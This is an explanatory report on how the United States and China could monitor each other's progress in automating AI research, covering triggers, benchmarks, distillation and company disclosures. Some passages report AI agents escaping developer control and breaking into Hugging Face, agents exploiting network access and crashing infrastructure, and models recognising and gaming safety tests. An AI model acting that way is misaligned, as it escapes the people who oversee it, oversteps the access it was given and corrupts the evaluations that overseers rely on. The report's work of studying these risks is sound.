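# What the United States and China can see of each other's progress in automating AI research

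## What there is to observe, and why it is hard to see

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and engineering, from writing code to choosing experiments. Several of the companies that build the most advanced systems openly pursue it. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic put full automation at 2028. Governments have reason to care, because AI systems that improve their own successors could speed up gains in all AI capabilities, including those used for cyber attacks and work on biological weapons. The United States and China could agree to slow down together, but each would want to know how far the other had got before committing, and to keep track afterwards.

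Before a government can judge whether its rival has automated AI research, it has to decide what that means, because published definitions differ. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. By that definition, every laboratory whose engineers work faster with a coding assistant has begun. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, cites a stricter definition, under which an AI system could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. The companies themselves still expect that to happen in the future.

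### A team hands over its work

A team of ten at an AI company might have the job of making model training cheaper. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides such work into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. The team might start by handing over the coding. Its members describe the program they want, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools) writes and debugs it, and the members read it. This already happens. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic engineer who had not written a line of code in five months because Claude, the company's model, wrote it instead.

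Next the team lets agents run the experiments. The agents spread jobs across many machines, watch for failures overnight and restart jobs that crash. Chan and colleagues point out that large training runs also call for rules of thumb and quick interventions, and that there is little data on how well AI systems handle this.

Choosing which experiments to run, which IFP calls research taste, is the last task the team hands over to AI. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers, fifteen of whom distinguished having ideas from carrying them out and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones. There are early signs of progress in automating this too. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance), and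 in some cases beat human experts.

By the end, the ten people set a goal and read reports. Seventeen of the interviewees described a similar path, from tools that speed researchers up, through agents that handle sub-tasks, to AI systems that carry out whole research cycles. The way the company does research has changed completely, but an outside observer might notice no difference. The same ten people arrive at the same building, and the company owns the same chips and pays a similar electricity bill.

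### Inputs, activity and outputs

A foreign intelligence service can look at the inputs to research (chips, electricity, staff), at its outputs (papers, released models, faster progress), or at who or what does the work in between, writing the code, running the experiments and picking the next ones.

Inputs are the most physical things to observe. IFP describes computing power, or compute, as a "crucial, observable input", since it consists of chips in data centres. But inputs only set an upper limit on what a laboratory could do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival powers and separates three uses of a laboratory's compute: serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. All three use the same chips, so counting the chips doesn't show how they are divided among these uses. Staff numbers are also ambiguous, because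 a laboratory that stops hiring may have automated its junior work or run short of money.

Outputs, such as new models, become visible late and have several possible causes. CSET reports that companies often use new models internally for research before releasing them. When a released model is much better than the last, the improvement may come from automated research, but it may also come from more chips, better data or distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

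The activity itself is the hardest to see, first because it need not leave a physical trace. Nuclear arms control had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that, for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, experts developed radiation detectors that told one type of missile from another by its neutrons, and trained specialists could check the readings against an objective standard. No comparable measurement distinguishes an experiment that an agent chose from one that a person chose, since both can reach the computer as the same command.

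The work also looks like ordinary computing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), measurements such as power draw may let an observer distinguish AI development from deployment (running finished models for users), but they are too coarse to identify a particular kind of development. Research automation blurs even that distinction, because an agent that writes training code is a finished model answering requests, so part of the research in an automated laboratory looks like deployment. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small clusters of chips, which inspectors would find harder to locate than one large site.

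The activity also happens on internal models, which a company uses but has not released. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave clear answers on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half of these expected the models to stay internal, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy argued that a released model helps competitors, and that compute used to serve the public cannot be used for research at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company estimated that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Those who expected release pointed to investors and the need for revenue. The sample was small and not random (157 of the 182 people approached did not take part),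 so this is evidence of what insiders expect, and weaker evidence of what companies will do.

Access to the other country's AI companies would help a great deal but would not settle everything. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and direct evidence from within the companies is needed. But the experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about where automation leads partly because they hold different assumptions about how AI research works, and new data may not reconcile them. A spy with a laboratory's full logs could report that AI systems write nearly all the code and still not know whether progress is about to accelerate.

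### Five candidate triggers

A trigger is an event or measured level that obliges the parties to an agreement to act when one of them reaches it. They might have to pause or admit inspectors, for instance. IFP proposes a milder response, in which companies move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or serving customers. There are at least five ways to define a trigger, and each requires a rival to establish a different fact.

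A compute threshold takes effect when a training run or a country's stock of AI chips exceeds a set size. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), such a limit would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models beneath it. To check whether a threshold has been crossed, each country has to establish how many chips the other has, where they are, and how much computing went into a single model.

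The parties could instead agree on a tested capability, such as completing, without help, a research task that would take an expert a week. Company safety frameworks already do something similar. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that they set capability thresholds at which the company must respond, for example by pausing deployment. Each side would then need to establish what the other's best model can do, even if no outsider has ever used that model.

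The share of research that AI systems do is a more direct measure of automation. Chan and colleagues offer several partial measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than people, but caution that no single one tracks automation perfectly. Such measures lag behind events, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), and neither of the companies it discusses has proposed a value that would trigger limits. A rival would have to find out, task by task, whether people or AI systems made the decisions inside the laboratory.

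A trigger based on the pace of progress takes effect when capabilities improve faster than an agreed rate. IFP describes Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a jump in cyber abilities and warns that automated research might bring jumps of that size every week or every day. The rival has to establish how fast the other side's unreleased models are improving and, if the trigger is aimed at automation, whether automation is the cause. Even the public evidence on American models is mixed. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while independent measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

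The remaining candidate is a reported incident, such as an agent escaping its developer's control. Such a report would suit the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to establish in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The rival has to verify that the incident happened and that the other side reported it in full. Even the developer may not know that an agent has escaped. When OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI learned of the escape from Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*.

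The United States and China have no agreed trigger. In November 2026 President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with President Xi Jinping, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what the guardrails would look like or how they would apply.

Part of the difficulty would remain even if the two countries were on friendly terms. A forecaster told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people. Chips are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to whether people or AI are doing the research. The share of research that AI does is much more closely related to the risk, but outsiders can hardly observe it.

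### Missing a crossing and imagining one

National technical means are the satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing that a state uses without the other side's help. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to verify compliance by these means and not to interfere with the other's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows this wording for a draft agreement on AI. Verification is a broader term. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. They argue that access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

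A state without such access has to rely on its own intelligence collection, which works best on inputs. IFP wants American agencies to look for large foreign concentrations of compute using satellite imagery, infrared sensing, intercepted signals, human sources and chip supply chain records. An infrared sensor that detects a data centre's heat cannot show who designed the experiment running there.

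Detection probability is the chance that a state notices when its rival has crossed a trigger. An agreement can hold without near-certain detection, because a government tempted to cheat weighs the potential gain against the chance of being caught. In Gan's illustrative example, a chance of about 32 per cent is enough to make a secret advance no better than compliance, provided that detection comes while the other side can still respond. This figure depends on national payoffs that Gan assumed rather than estimated. Even if a 32 per cent chance is enough to deter cheating, a state that cheats anyway would still go undetected about two times in three.

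A false alarm is a finding that the rival has crossed a trigger when it has not. Gan's model has no false alarms, because every finding in it is true. A real intelligence service has to decide how much evidence to require. The less it requires, the more crossings it will catch, but the more often it will accuse governments that kept their word. Small error rates also add up. If a service reviews its rival every month, with an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is about 70 per cent. A state in Gan's model responds to a finding by restarting development, so a single false alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping.

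These errors arise in different ways depending on the trigger. A service that estimates compute might mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for an AI cluster. One that tracks the pace of progress might credit AI with a clever idea that came from human researchers.

### An open society with closed models

The United States is an open society and China's political system is closed, but the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, while Chinese laboratories publish many of theirs as open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model.

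Chinese analysts can learn much about the American side from public sources. IFP reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for the technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development. California law protects employees of these companies who report catastrophic dangers. But technical work has become less open. In 2020, OpenAI published detailed information on the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3, one of its early language models. Companies now keep much of the crucial information on automated research to themselves.

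An American engineer can download a Chinese model and test it indefinitely without learning how much of the research behind it was done by AI agents. IFP judges that companies disclose very little about how they develop AI, whether or not they publish the weights. It also recommends that American agencies target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads and computer systems for intelligence collection, which suggests that testing the downloadable models leaves much unanswered.

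The same report puts Chinese and open-weight models around eight months behind the frontier. If that is right, the most advanced research automation is probably inside American companies. Chinese intelligence services can follow the public argument about it but cannot try the models. American services can examine Chinese products in detail but can see very little of what happens inside Chinese institutions. It is unclear which country sees more, and the answer may well differ for chips, finished models and the research itself.

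## Published papers, released models and outside tests

American analysts can learn more about research automation from a Chinese laboratory's publications when they describe work the laboratory has done rather than work it hopes to do.

### Chinese accounts of self-improving AI

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions released the paper *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes lasting improvements to itself that its successors inherit, and it describes five stages. The list below follows CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), which summarises what appears to be the same framework.

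1. The system carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed.
2. It chooses for itself how to upgrade.
3. It works out what new information or experience it needs.
4. It adapts to changes after its developer has put it into use.
5. It refines the methods by which AI systems improve, and its successors inherit the refinements.

The paper is a plan at most. According to CNA, it gives no timetable and presents the path as much clearer in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the paper offers no practical road map. She added that it describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. That would make a trigger tied to the fifth stage hard to apply, because the two governments could disagree for months about whether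 anyone had reached it.

The paper shows that researchers at ByteDance, a leading Chinese company, think automated research could give model developers a competitive advantage, but it isn't evidence about what the company's internal systems do. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told policymakers and investors in March that developers had begun to see an "implementable and actionable path" to self-evolution (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Her remark isn't evidence about what internal systems do either. Z.ai's plan to spend part of a $5 billion fundraising on a "fully self-training system" is only a statement of intent.

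In March 2026 MiniMax, another Chinese developer, described how its reinforcement learning team, which trains models by rewarding them for success at tasks, uses a model called M2.7. A researcher and an agent discuss an idea for an experiment. The agent then reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. While the experiment runs, the agent reads the logs, finds faults, corrects the code and analyses the results. People step in only for critical decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 does 30 to 50 per cent of this workflow.

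MiniMax's M2.7 model worked alone for more than 100 rounds on a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Each round, it studied failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30 per cent improvement on its internal tests. The company also forecasts that self-evolution will become fully autonomous.

If the account is accurate, MiniMax had moved well beyond coding assistance by early 2026. But outsiders can't check the 30 to 50 per cent figure, and MiniMax doesn't explain whether it refers to steps, working hours or decisions. Because the company sells AI agents, it has a commercial reason to choose the most flattering measure.

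Anyone with M2.7's weights could check one part of MiniMax's account. The company entered the model in 22 machine learning competitions, each small enough to run on a single modest chip, and gave it 24 hours in each of three trials. MiniMax reports that M2.7 won medals in 66.6 per cent of the competitions on average, compared with 75.7 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Repeating the experiment would provide some evidence of M2.7's ability to do machine learning work, but would not show how much of that work it does at MiniMax.

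Technical reports, which often accompany open weights, are far more detailed about the models themselves. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) states that M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active at any one time, and that MiniMax trained it on 29.2 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). The report also describes failed experiments, which American laboratories could then avoid repeating. In one, MiniMax tried a form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text to each other) that needs less computation, and the score on one test with very long texts fell from 90 to 72.

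The report repeats that M2.7 diagnoses failed training runs on the company's own infrastructure and edits its own scaffold, and calls this an early form of self-evolution. MiniMax's download page for the weights attributes the 100 rounds of scaffold work to "an internal version" of M2.7, so the model that did the work may differ from the one outsiders can test.

Technical reports also contain incidental evidence of how laboratories use agents. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, searched them for security incidents and found agents that exploited network access and sometimes crashed internal infrastructure. He found no admission that an agent had broken out of a properly secured environment. This is only weak evidence that none has, since Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Developers publish safety results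 less often than architectural details. The research firm SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

### How an evaluator tests a downloaded model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its staff ran the model on cloud-based Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends (CAISI, 2026). Because a wrong setting can make a good model score poorly, they re-ran GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, and checked that their score matched DeepSeek's published one. For tasks that take many steps, they connected the model to a standard agent program and capped how much text it could process.

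CAISI committed to nine benchmarks before it saw the results. Two were not public, so developers should have had no chance to train on them. One was a part of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, and the other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Some of the results, in per cent of tasks solved, were as follows.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
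|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, held out) | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |

To combine benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats a model as a student with ability θ and a task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

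p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the ability and difficulty scores that best fit all the results, giving each of the five subject areas equal weight. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

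CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier because it performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about that old. In its own report, DeepSeek rated the model as level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark but 34 behind on PortBench, the held-out one. This difference could mean that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on public tests, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern. PortBench may just be harder and therefore better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The scores support CAISI's ranking of the models but don't show why DeepSeek's figures were more favourable.

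CAISI is also part of a government with an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the Commerce Secretary's conclusion that "American AI dominates". Committing to benchmarks in advance is a good safeguard against bias. CAISI has also reported a result that favored DeepSeek, finding that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Even so, Beijing would be unlikely to accept CAISI as the referee for an agreement.

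A later test covered only cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), came out in July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model and before the company's own deadline for releasing the weights. The testers ran only some of their usual evaluations because of how the model was hosted.

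One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In the other test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks a month earlier.

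None of these tests measures whether a model can do AI research. PortBench comes closest, but translating a program is a well-defined engineering task. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness rose in Chinese models from almost none to near American levels in a few months. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may be a poor guide to what it does in real work.

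### Estimates of the gap

Estimates of China's lag range from three months to over a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports two of these estimates, one from Epoch AI and one from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

| Source of the estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September 2026, via Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
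| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models | About 8 months |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Chinese and open-weight models and the frontier | Around 8 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best American models on a simulated cyber attack | Step 17 against step 28.5 of 32 |
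| President Trump | China and the United States | At least a year |

DeepSeek and CAISI assessed the same model, but their estimates of how far it trails American models differ by six months, partly because they used different benchmarks. The gap also varies by subject. V4 Pro is practically level with the best American models in mathematics, partly because they all score close to full marks and the tests can no longer separate them. The gap is still wide in cyber attacks. An official who thinks mainly about cyber weapons could reasonably believe that China is further behind than an official who looks at mathematics scores would.

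The estimates also compare different groups of models. Mozilla's figure is for open-weight models, which include some American ones and exclude any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private. Epoch compared two particular products. Timing also affects the estimates, because models improve in jumps. Suppose a new Chinese model matches what American companies released eight months ago. If no better Chinese model appears for two months, the measured gap grows to ten months, even if Chinese researchers are working as fast as before.

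President Trump's figure is a politician's judgement, with no published method to compare with the others. He may have been thinking of unreleased American models, which he could know more about than the public does. If an American company uses a model for three months before releasing it, the gap between the best models in existence could be three months larger than the gap between released ones. But Chinese companies also have internal models, and how long they use them before release is unknown.

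These differences matter because the size of the lead limits how long the United States might be willing to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that Chinese projects will overtake democracies that slow by more than their lead. On that view, a four-month lead allows a much shorter pause than a twelve-month one. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

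### The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to the best American models available to the public. In reaction, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day. Yet much of the evidence of DeepSeek's progress had been public since December 2024, when the company released V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek published V3's weights and a technical report that described the design and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million.

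DeepSeek is a useful test of open-source intelligence because the information about it was free and in English. Some specialists had followed the company closely, but investors and much of Washington had not paid attention, though they had access to the same information. American intelligence agencies have not made public what they had concluded beforehand.

Many people then made the opposite mistake. Commentators often repeated the $5.6 million as the cost of the whole project, but it covered one training run and left out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and chip purchases. Qian argues that many Americans are still "living in the DeepSeek shock". Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, but people suspect the benchmarks have missed some secret advantage. She finds that they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities,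 and treat single examples as representative.

The same public material can lead a government to miss that a threshold has been crossed or to raise a false alarm, depending on what it already expects. A government that had just been surprised by DeepSeek might read the five-stage paper as a progress report. One that had grown used to Chinese models being eight months behind might dismiss MiniMax's account as marketing. Publishing more would not fix this by itself. Analysts would help more by stating in advance which published findings would change their minds.

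### What China can learn from American papers and products

Chinese analysts have fewer technical details to work with, but American companies still publish research papers and system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A rival can learn from a system card how well a model does on research tasks, but generally little about how it was trained.

Papers can reveal more about how research is done. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem, and two human researchers made modest progress on it in about a week. AI agents then worked on it for a total of 800 hours and came close to solving it. A Chinese laboratory can learn from this that agents can make real progress on an open research question, and it can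 try something similar. It can't tell how much of Anthropic's other research works this way, and companies are more likely to publish successful experiments than failed ones.

Chinese engineers can also pay to use American models, directly or through intermediaries, and test them as CAISI tests Chinese ones. But the seller keeps control over what the customer sees:

- UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with the companies' safeguards switched off, in order to measure their full abilities. The public versions have safeguards, so an outside tester may underestimate what the same model can do inside its developer's offices.
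- When CAISI ran V4 Pro, it could keep the model's internal reasoning. American companies increasingly obscure theirs, according to Tom's Hardware.
- A customer has to send every question to the company's computers. Secret test questions may not stay secret, and the company can close the account.

American testers therefore get a closer look at Chinese models than Chinese testers get at American ones.

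### What distillation can teach

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each allege that competitors have run distillation campaigns against their models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. Tom's Hardware reports that distillation is widely believed to explain much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it does.

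Distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger model's answers, can transfer a good deal of skill. Answers to programming questions make the student better at programming, and answers that design experiments or find the fault in a failed training run could make it better at AI research. A rival could use distillation to automate more of its own research without knowing how the American company that built the stronger model organises its research. The rival would learn more if it could also see the stronger model's full reasoning, which is one reason for companies to hide it.

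A released model's answers don't contain its developer's training data, failed experiments or computer code. They also don't show which experiments the developer's agents are running, how much computing power those agents use, or how often a person overrules them. A model can't give reliable information about these things unless its developer trained it on them or supplied them. If a rival asked Claude what share of Anthropic's research is done by AI systems, Claude would answer from public information or guess.

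An American company that detects one of these campaigns can also study the questions to work out which skills the rival is trying to acquire. A sudden increase in questions about experiment design, for instance, might suggest that the rival wants to automate research, although the rival could equally be building a product for scientists. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's account of what it found.

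Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, argues that distillation does not explain all Chinese progress. In written testimony for a House select committee hearing in April 2026, Chan pointed to engineering advances by Chinese laboratories. Moonshot AI developed a form of attention that greatly reduces the computing power and memory needed for long texts. Alibaba and others have worked on quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Chan acknowledges that extreme compression can make a model worse.

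These examples support his argument because a model's answers don't reveal how to build an attention mechanism that needs less computation. Chinese engineers had to work that out themselves or learn it from published research. MiniMax's technical report also supports it. The company used a hybrid form of attention in an earlier model, found weaknesses at larger scale and went back to the standard form, while Moonshot went ahead with a hybrid design. Companies that were merely copying American answers would have had no reason to run these experiments or reach different conclusions. But both examples concern efficiency, so they don't show how much of the models' ability in coding or reasoning came from distillation.

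The coming months may provide better evidence. Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and if Chinese models then fell further behind, that would suggest distillation had mattered. But Washington tightened Chinese access to rented chips at around the same time, so it would be hard to say how much each change contributed. Tom's Hardware suggests that the two together could widen the gap to nine months.

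### What a finished model leaves out

Even researchers who build self-improving systems, and can see everything inside them, find it hard to show that the improvement process itself is getting better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 114 studies of such systems. Of the 90 that claimed recursive self-improvement, 90 per cent tested the final product beyond the tasks used in development, but only 22 per cent ran the whole process more than once and checked the results.

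The best evidence would come from a swap test. A researcher takes an early and a late version of the system that proposes improvements, gives both the same starting model and the same budget, and compares the models they produce. If the later version produces a better model, the process for improving models has itself improved. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement process, only four made such a comparison.

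A foreign government can't run a swap test with a downloaded model. To run one on DeepSeek's research, CAISI would need successive versions of whatever combination of people, agents and software chooses DeepSeek's experiments, but it has only the released model's weights. A team of people and a team of agents could, in principle, produce exactly the same weights. CAISI also couldn't tell from the weights whether DeepSeek was already using a better model. China has the same problem with American models, and it doesn't get their weights.

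## What companies disclose to the public and to governments

Some American companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and Chinese analysts can read them as easily as anyone else. Anthropic released its most detailed figures on 17 September 2026. By 7.19 the next morning in Beijing, the Chinese technology site IT之家 had described the results and much of the method in Chinese (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

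### Research that Claude "leads"

The main figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of work under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

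To build the index, Anthropic needed a list of what its researchers do. The standard American list of job tasks, O*NET, was too general to be much help. Epoch AI points out that one of its tasks for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Anthropic sampled its own work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks, which it sorted into 378 narrow categories and a smaller number of broad ones. Claude then examined how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

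Claude rated its own contribution to Anthropic's AI R&D. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of self-rating and the industry's lack of a standard method. The records could also mislead any rater. If a researcher changes her mind about an experiment over lunch and then types one line to an agent, the written record makes the agent look more independent than it was.

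The headline figure could also change quickly because it depends on the boundary between AL3 and AL4. At least 64 per cent of Anthropic's work was at AL3 in August. If researchers began to supervise that work a little less closely, much of it could move to AL4 within weeks, and the index would rise sharply without any new model. Whether the index reached a trigger of, say, 50 per cent would depend on what counts as "close" direction, which a foreign government would have to take on trust.

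Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time, and that they made over a billion decisions in August. A Chinese analyst can learn from these figures that the company uses agents on a very large scale, but not whether the agents are fixing small bugs or designing experiments.

### Counting code and announcing milestones

Companies have published shares of AI-written code for longer. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. Even this simple figure is easy to misreport. The Decoder put Claude's share at over 90 per cent of the code in its headline, but at more than 80 per cent of production code in the article.

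Google's figures for AI-written code show how much the definition matters. In June 2024 its researchers wrote that AI completed about half of code characters, a measure that compared accepted suggestions with what engineers typed by hand. Four months later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The lower figure reflects a different definition and does not mean that Google's use of AI had halved.

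In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

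Chinese companies also publish figures on how much of their code AI writes. When MiniMax released its M2.5 model in February 2026, it said the model wrote 80 per cent of the company's newly committed code.

| Company and date | Claim | What it measures | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Research work that Claude leads | Claude |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Code merged into the codebase | Anthropic |
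| OpenAI, September 2026 | Milestone reached | Ability to do well-defined tasks of a few days | OpenAI |
| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | New code, accepted by engineers | Google |
| MiniMax, February 2026 | 80% | Newly committed code | MiniMax |
| MiniMax, March 2026 | 30 to 50% | One team's research workflow | MiniMax |

MiniMax and Anthropic report nearly the same share of AI-written code, although most estimates put Chinese models months behind the American frontier. It is more likely that the share of code is a poor measure of how much AI is speeding up research than that MiniMax has used a weaker model to automate its engineering as far as Anthropic has. Once engineers stop writing code themselves, the share approaches 100 per cent at any company, regardless of what else its models can do.

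More code doesn't mean proportionately more research either. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his personal opinion, explains why with the example of an engineer who spends half her time deciding what to write and half writing it. If coding became instant and each piece of code still needed as much deciding, she could spend all her time deciding, and her output would only double. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that much of the extra code needed less thought, perhaps because engineers now try ideas that once weren't worth the effort.

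### What outsiders would need to know

According to CSET's January 2026 workshop report, evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. CSET says the gaps exist because companies have little incentive to collect the information, it may be commercially sensitive, and they may share it selectively to attract investment.

Its experts listed indicators and marked which were especially valuable and which were easy to collect. Only two kinds of evidence from inside companies received both marks: researchers' own impressions and the pace of research progress. A company can measure that pace by how much compute it needs to reach a fixed result in training. A new method that reaches the same result with half the compute is a sizeable advance, even if the company releases nothing.

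IFP builds on this list and asks for finer detail, including:

- how often people review or overrule AI systems on each type of task;
- how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed;
- how far internal models outperform released ones;
- how much of each improvement comes from better algorithms, more data, distillation or other causes.

Anthropic's September figures partly cover the first two items. The company published the number of agents on its most-used internal platform and the share of research compute spent on safety in one week of July (about 6 per cent, or 12 per cent for AI-driven research). An analyst cannot tell from either figure who designed the experiments.

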